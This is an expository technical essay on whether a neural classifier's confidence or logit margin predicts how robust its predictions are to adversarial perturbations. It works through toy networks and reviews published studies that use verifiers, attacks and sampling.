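Measuring an exact radius can take hours per picture, while a network computes its confidence every time it classifies one. If confident predictions were reliably robust, nobody would need a verifier to find the fragile pictures. The idea is plausible, because a small change shouldn't easily overturn a prediction when no other class comes close. But it combines three separate questions:

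- Within one network, do the pictures it classifies more confidently have larger radii?
- Is a network that is more confident overall also more robust?
- Are adversarial examples themselves confident errors?

### What the logit margin guarantees

Suppose that near a picture, the logit margin can't change by more than L per unit of L-infinity distance. A change of size r then lowers the margin by at most L × r, so

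radius ≥ margin ÷ L

In a ReLU network, L is the largest L1 norm of the margin's gradient in the neighbourhood. For a linear classifier the gradient is the same everywhere, so the two sides are equal, apart from the limits on pixel values.

In the two-input network from the first section, the margin never changes by more than 2 per unit of distance. At (0, 0) the margin is 1, so the lower bound on the radius is 0.5, which is also the exact radius. At (−0.5, 0) the margin and bound are the same, but the exact radius is 0.75, because the input has to move some way before either ReLU switches on. The network is equally confident about both inputs, but the second is 50% further from its nearest adversarial example.

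A picture with a larger margin can have a smaller radius if its margin also falls more steeply. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about the bound. The bound limits how close an adversarial example can be, but it doesn't guarantee that the radii follow the same order as the margins. Whether the orders agree depends on how much the slope varies from picture to picture, which we can learn only by measuring.

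### Raising confidence without moving the boundary

Confidence depends on how far each of the other logits lies below the highest one. Call each of these differences a gap. Then

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + the sum of e^(−gap) over the other classes)

With two classes, confidence depends only on the margin, and a margin of 1 gives a confidence of 73%. Multiplying every logit in the two-input network by 10 raises the confidence at (0, 0) to 99.995%, but the boundary doesn't move, so the radius is still 0.5. The bound doesn't change either, because the margin and L both become ten times larger.

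A network can therefore be far more confident than another and exactly as robust. Defensive distillation inflated the logits in much this way.

With more than two classes, multiplying the logits can also change which of two pictures has the higher confidence. Suppose a network has ten classes. On picture A, one rival is 2 below the top logit and the rest are far lower, which gives a confidence of 88%. On picture B, all nine rivals are 3 below, which gives 69%. Tripling every logit raises the confidences to 99.75% for A and 99.89% for B, so B now has the higher confidence, although neither radius has changed. Such multiplication never changes the order of the margins, which makes the margin a better candidate than confidence for predicting radii within one network.

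### How confident an adversarial example can be

At the nearest adversarial example, the two leading classes tie, so neither can exceed 50% confidence (with ten classes, both could be as low as 10%). Confident errors are therefore further from the input. For a wrong class to reach the 97.6% that Goodfellow and colleagues reported in 2014, its logit must exceed the correct class's by at least 3.7. Since the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance, such an error must be at least 3.7 ÷ L beyond the boundary. In a linear classifier with two classes, the nearest error as confident as the original prediction is exactly twice as far from the input as the nearest adversarial example.

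That extra distance also depends on the size of the logits. In the two-input network, the nearest input misclassified with 97.6% confidence is about 2.4 from (0, 0), nearly five times the radius. If we multiply the logits by 100, there is one at 0.519, less than 4% beyond the radius. Reports of highly confident errors therefore partly reflect the size of a network's logits.

A complete verifier could directly measure the distance to the nearest confident error. It would search for the nearest input where a wrong class outscores the correct one by a chosen margin, rather than one where their scores are equal.

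### Radii of correct, misclassified and attacked pictures

Liu and colleagues compared the radii of correct and wrong predictions in 2020. For this they measured the distance from any input, right or wrong, to the nearest point where the network's answer changes. (Under the definition in the first section, a misclassified picture has a radius of zero.)

On the small MNIST network for which they had exact values, with 100 inputs of each kind, the distances were much larger for correctly classified pictures than for misclassified or attacked ones, but the researchers show them only as a plot. The averages that they give in numbers are lower bounds from an incomplete verifier, for just ten inputs of each kind:

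| Inputs | MNIST, 3 × 30 units | MNIST, convolutional | CIFAR-10, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 0.0227 | 0.0175 | 0.0017 |
| Misclassified | 0.0056 | 0.0064 | 0.0009 |
| One-step attack, epsilon 0.1 | 0.0091 | 0.0055 | 0.0017 |
| One-step attack, epsilon 0.05 | 0.0066 | 0.0032 | 0.0016 |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | 0.0003 |
| HopSkipJump attack | 0.0009 | 0.0011 | 0.0002 |

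Correctly classified pictures had a higher average bound than misclassified ones on all 34 networks tested, usually by a factor of about two to four. Ten inputs is a small sample, but a difference in the same direction on every network is unlikely to be due to chance.

The last two attacks produced tiny values because both search for the closest adversarial example. They stop just across the boundary, where a small change restores the original class. The one-step attack moves every pixel by the full epsilon and can land much deeper inside the wrong class. On the CIFAR-10 network, its examples were about as far from a boundary as the correctly classified pictures were. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the network's low accuracy of 74%, which they think leaves large regions where adversarial examples can lie. The size of the step may matter as much, because even the smaller step of 0.05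 was about 30 times the average bound for a correctly classified picture.

An input's distance to a change of answer can therefore expose some wrong predictions but not all. On the convolutional MNIST network, rejecting every input with a bound below 0.01 removed 75% of the misclassified images, 95% of the examples from the larger one-step attack, and all examples from the other attacks. It also removed 3% of the correctly classified images. On CIFAR-10, the same approach helped little against the one-step attack.

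These experiments compare right answers with wrong ones without recording the network's confidence. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so the results are what we would expect if inputs with small margins also had small radii. The experiments don't test whether, among correct predictions, the more confident ones are more robust.

### Correlations measured with attacks

Ngnawé and colleagues did test this, but with an attack in place of a verifier. They took robustly trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, mostly from a public collection, and used an attack called FAB to estimate the distance from each of the 10,000 test pictures to the boundary. They then compared the order of the estimated distances with the order of the logit margins, using the *Kendall correlation*:

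correlation = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

The correlation was strong for most of the networks and reached 0.86, which means that about 93% of pairs of pictures were in the same order by margin as by robustness. When the two orders agree perfectly, a single cut-off on the margin separates the robust pictures from the fragile ones at any epsilon. On the networks with strong correlations, the margin was very good at picking out the pictures that the attack could change within 8/255.

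Two CIFAR-10 networks were exceptions, with much weaker correlations and many false alarms. Both came from training methods that directly try to increase the distance to the boundary. An input can evidently be far from the boundary without having a correspondingly large margin, so the correlation has to be checked for each network. For these two, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional model to predict the distance using the network's last hidden layer, which improved the correlation.

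This is weaker evidence than exact radii would be, because the correlation would look too strong if the attack overestimated the distance more when the margin was large. The researchers checked their distances against AutoAttack at 8/255, and the two estimates of robust accuracy differed by 1.3 points on average for CIFAR-10 and 0.48 for CIFAR-100. But both attacks may miss the same adversarial examples. Radii often differ severalfold between pictures, though, so an error of about 10% in each distance would hardly change their order.

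The study also leaves out conventional networks, because the researchers doubted that distances mean much when an attack can change practically every prediction. Most exact radii come from conventional MNIST networks, so the study's results barely overlap with the exact measurements.

Testing a prediction with random noise takes less computation than attacking it. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) compares confidence with whether a prediction flips under changes such as Gaussian noise. But a prediction can stay the same under heavy noise even when the image has a very small robustness radius.

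No published study appears to correlate confidence, or the logit margin, with exact robustness radii. The closest evidence is Weng and colleagues' exact distances from 2018. On average, classes with lower logits were further from the picture, as the margin bound would suggest. But that compares different target classes for the same pictures, and a network could show this pattern even if the pictures it classified confidently were no more robust than the rest.

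Bosman and colleagues have published their networks and data, so the missing comparison would be easy to make. With 100 pictures per network, even a rank correlation of about 0.2 would be statistically significant.

### The margin above which no input can flip

A verifier can also find how large the logit margin must be before a given change to an input can't overturn the prediction, whatever the input. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) computes this threshold. The paper calls the margin "confidence", but it isn't a probability.

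Their program, VHAGaR, builds on the mixed-integer method of Tjeng and colleagues. It treats both the original input and the changed input as unknown, and solves this problem:

- maximise the margin of the original input,
- subject to the changed input being within the allowed perturbation of the original,
- and to the network giving the changed input a different class.

The answer is the largest margin that the perturbation can overturn. In the two-input network, a change of 0.25 lowers the margin by at most 0.5, and it can overturn a margin of exactly 0.5 at the input (0.25, 0.25). Every input with a larger margin is safe from a change of that size.

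The problem contains two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs that may need splitting. To save time, VHAGaR looks for relations between the copies. For example, if the perturbation only blackens one corner of a picture, units that don't depend on that corner must have the same value in both copies. VHAGaR also runs an attack from thousands of inputs at once to find confident predictions that the perturbation can overturn. If the search doesn't finish in three hours, the result is an interval.

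The table gives thresholds for L-infinity changes on three MNIST networks, averaged over pairs of original and target classes. Percentages are shares of the largest margin any input can have.

| Network | Largest possible margin | Largest margin in the dataset | Threshold at 0.05 | Threshold at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ReLUs, PGD training | 3.3 | 73% | 57% to 58% | 80% to 81% |
| conv1, 550 ReLUs | 38.6 | 30% | 23% to 44% | 49% to 59% |
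| conv2, 2,077 ReLUs | 147 | 42% | 25% | 49% to 50% |

At an epsilon of 0.1, every network's average threshold is above the largest margin of any picture in the dataset, so the guarantee covers few real digits, if any. At 0.05, it can cover some digits on the first network and on conv2.

These figures also show that the confidence needed to guarantee robustness depends on the network. For an input change of 0.05, the threshold on the first network is a margin of about 1.9. Any prediction with more than 87% confidence has at least that margin, so it is guaranteed to withstand the change. On conv2 the threshold is about 37. At a margin just below that, the probabilities of all the other classes add up to less than one part in 10^14, yet the same size of change can still overturn the prediction for some input.

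The search covers every possible image, so the input that sets the threshold may look like noise, and real digits might need a smaller margin. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also searched a dataset of 70,000 images for predictions that a change of 0.05 could overturn. The largest margin they found among these was 26% of the maximum on the first network and 12% on conv2, about half the thresholds in the table. But this search can miss cases. On conv2, the largest margin it found at an epsilon of 0.1 was only 8%, when the true figure must be at least 12% because every change within 0.05 is also within 0.1.

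The researchers also tested a conventionally trained network with 100 ReLUs, though not for L-infinity changes in general. When every pixel could brighten by the same amount, up to 0.25, the network's threshold was 54% to 55% of the largest possible margin, and the largest margin in the dataset was 45%. With PGD training, the threshold was 37% to 38% and the largest margin in the dataset was 73%. Many more real digits could therefore have a guarantee after PGD training, although the comparison covers only one network of each kind.

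Thresholds also vary with the wrong class. When a 5 × 5 pixel black square covers the centre of a picture, conv1 can't misclassify a 5 as a 4 if the margin is above 2, but ruling out a 0 takes a margin above 13. Even a large margin gives little protection when the digit is moved. For a shift of one to three pixels in each direction, the threshold was 93% of the largest possible margin on conv1 and 99% on conv2.

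### Confidence thresholds on tabular data

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, set the threshold on the probability itself. They call a network globally robust above a confidence of, say, 75% if no input with a higher confidence has a neighbour in another class. A neighbour is an input whose features each differ by no more than a chosen amount.

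Like VHAGaR, their method verifies two copies of the network side by side, here with Marabou, a complete verifier that succeeded Reluplex. Marabou can't handle the exponential in the confidence formula, so the researchers replace it with an approximation made of 35 straight segments. With n classes, the approximation can understate the confidence by up to

(n − 2) ÷ (√(n − 1) + 1)²

plus a small error from the segments. The main term is zero for two classes, 0.17 for three and 0.33 for five. For the ten classes of MNIST it would be 0.5, so the method in its present form is of little use there.

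Athavale and colleagues tested four networks of up to 50 units on tables of personal data. For a network that rates credit risk, they found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 70% and proved robustness above 75%. For the other three, which predict income, law school results and reoffending, they report proofs of robustness at every confidence level above 50%.

These proofs may show less about robustness than they seem to. The income and law school networks have two classes, so their confidence is exactly 50% on the decision boundary and slightly higher on either side. Wherever changing a continuous feature can change the answer, there are neighbouring inputs in different classes with confidences just above 50%. So either the continuous features never change these networks' answers, or the proofs actually cover only confidences somewhat above 50%.

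The proof for the credit network held at every distance tested, up to 1.0. If its features run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1.0 makes every input a neighbour of every other. Because the network predicts both classes, the proof would then show only that its confidence never exceeds 75%. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a network with low confidence can pass such a test without being robust.

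### Estimating robustness from a sample

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, gave up the guarantee for every input to handle larger networks. They sampled many pictures and recorded the network's confidence on each one and the distance at which its prediction changes. For any confidence level, they then took the smallest distance among the sampled pictures that the network classified with at least that much confidence.

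Suppose the sample has four pictures, with confidences of 60%, 80%, 90% and 99% and distances of 0.01, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.05. A new picture with 70% confidence gets an estimate of 0.02, the smallest distance among the three pictures with higher confidence. One with 95% confidence gets 0.05.

With enough pictures, this smallest distance comes with a statistical guarantee. In one setting, Blohm and colleagues sampled 989,534 pictures, enough to give a 99% probability that fewer than 1% of new pictures at or above a given confidence level have a smaller distance than the estimate. The guarantee covers all confidence levels that at least 1% of pictures reach. The required sample doesn't grow with the size of the network or the picture. The largest network they tested had almost 9.5 million weights.

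The guarantee depends on the distances used to compute it. A complete verifier was too slow, so most of the experiments used either PGD or an incomplete verifier. PGD gives only upper bounds on the true radii, so results based on it guarantee nothing about those radii. The incomplete verifier gives lower bounds, so a guarantee based on it also holds for the true radii, though it may greatly underestimate them. That version used 31,635 pictures and allowed the radii of up to 5% of new pictures to fall below the estimate.

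The estimates held up on separate test pictures in 211 of 230 trials on 40 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They held up in 78 of 80 trials with the incomplete verifier and 133 of 150 with PGD. The failures don't necessarily contradict the theory, because it assumes that the sample comes from the same source as new pictures, and Blohm and colleagues had to make their samples by adding noise to existing pictures. They also measured the test pictures with the same tool as the sample, so the trials show that the estimates carry over to new pictures but don't show that PGD's distances are correct.

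The method also does not show that confidence predicts robustness. The estimate can never fall as confidence rises, because each higher level takes the minimum distance over fewer of the same pictures. It would tend to rise even if confidence and distance were unrelated. Shuffling the confidences among the sampled pictures and repeating the calculation would show how much of the rise comes from this effect.
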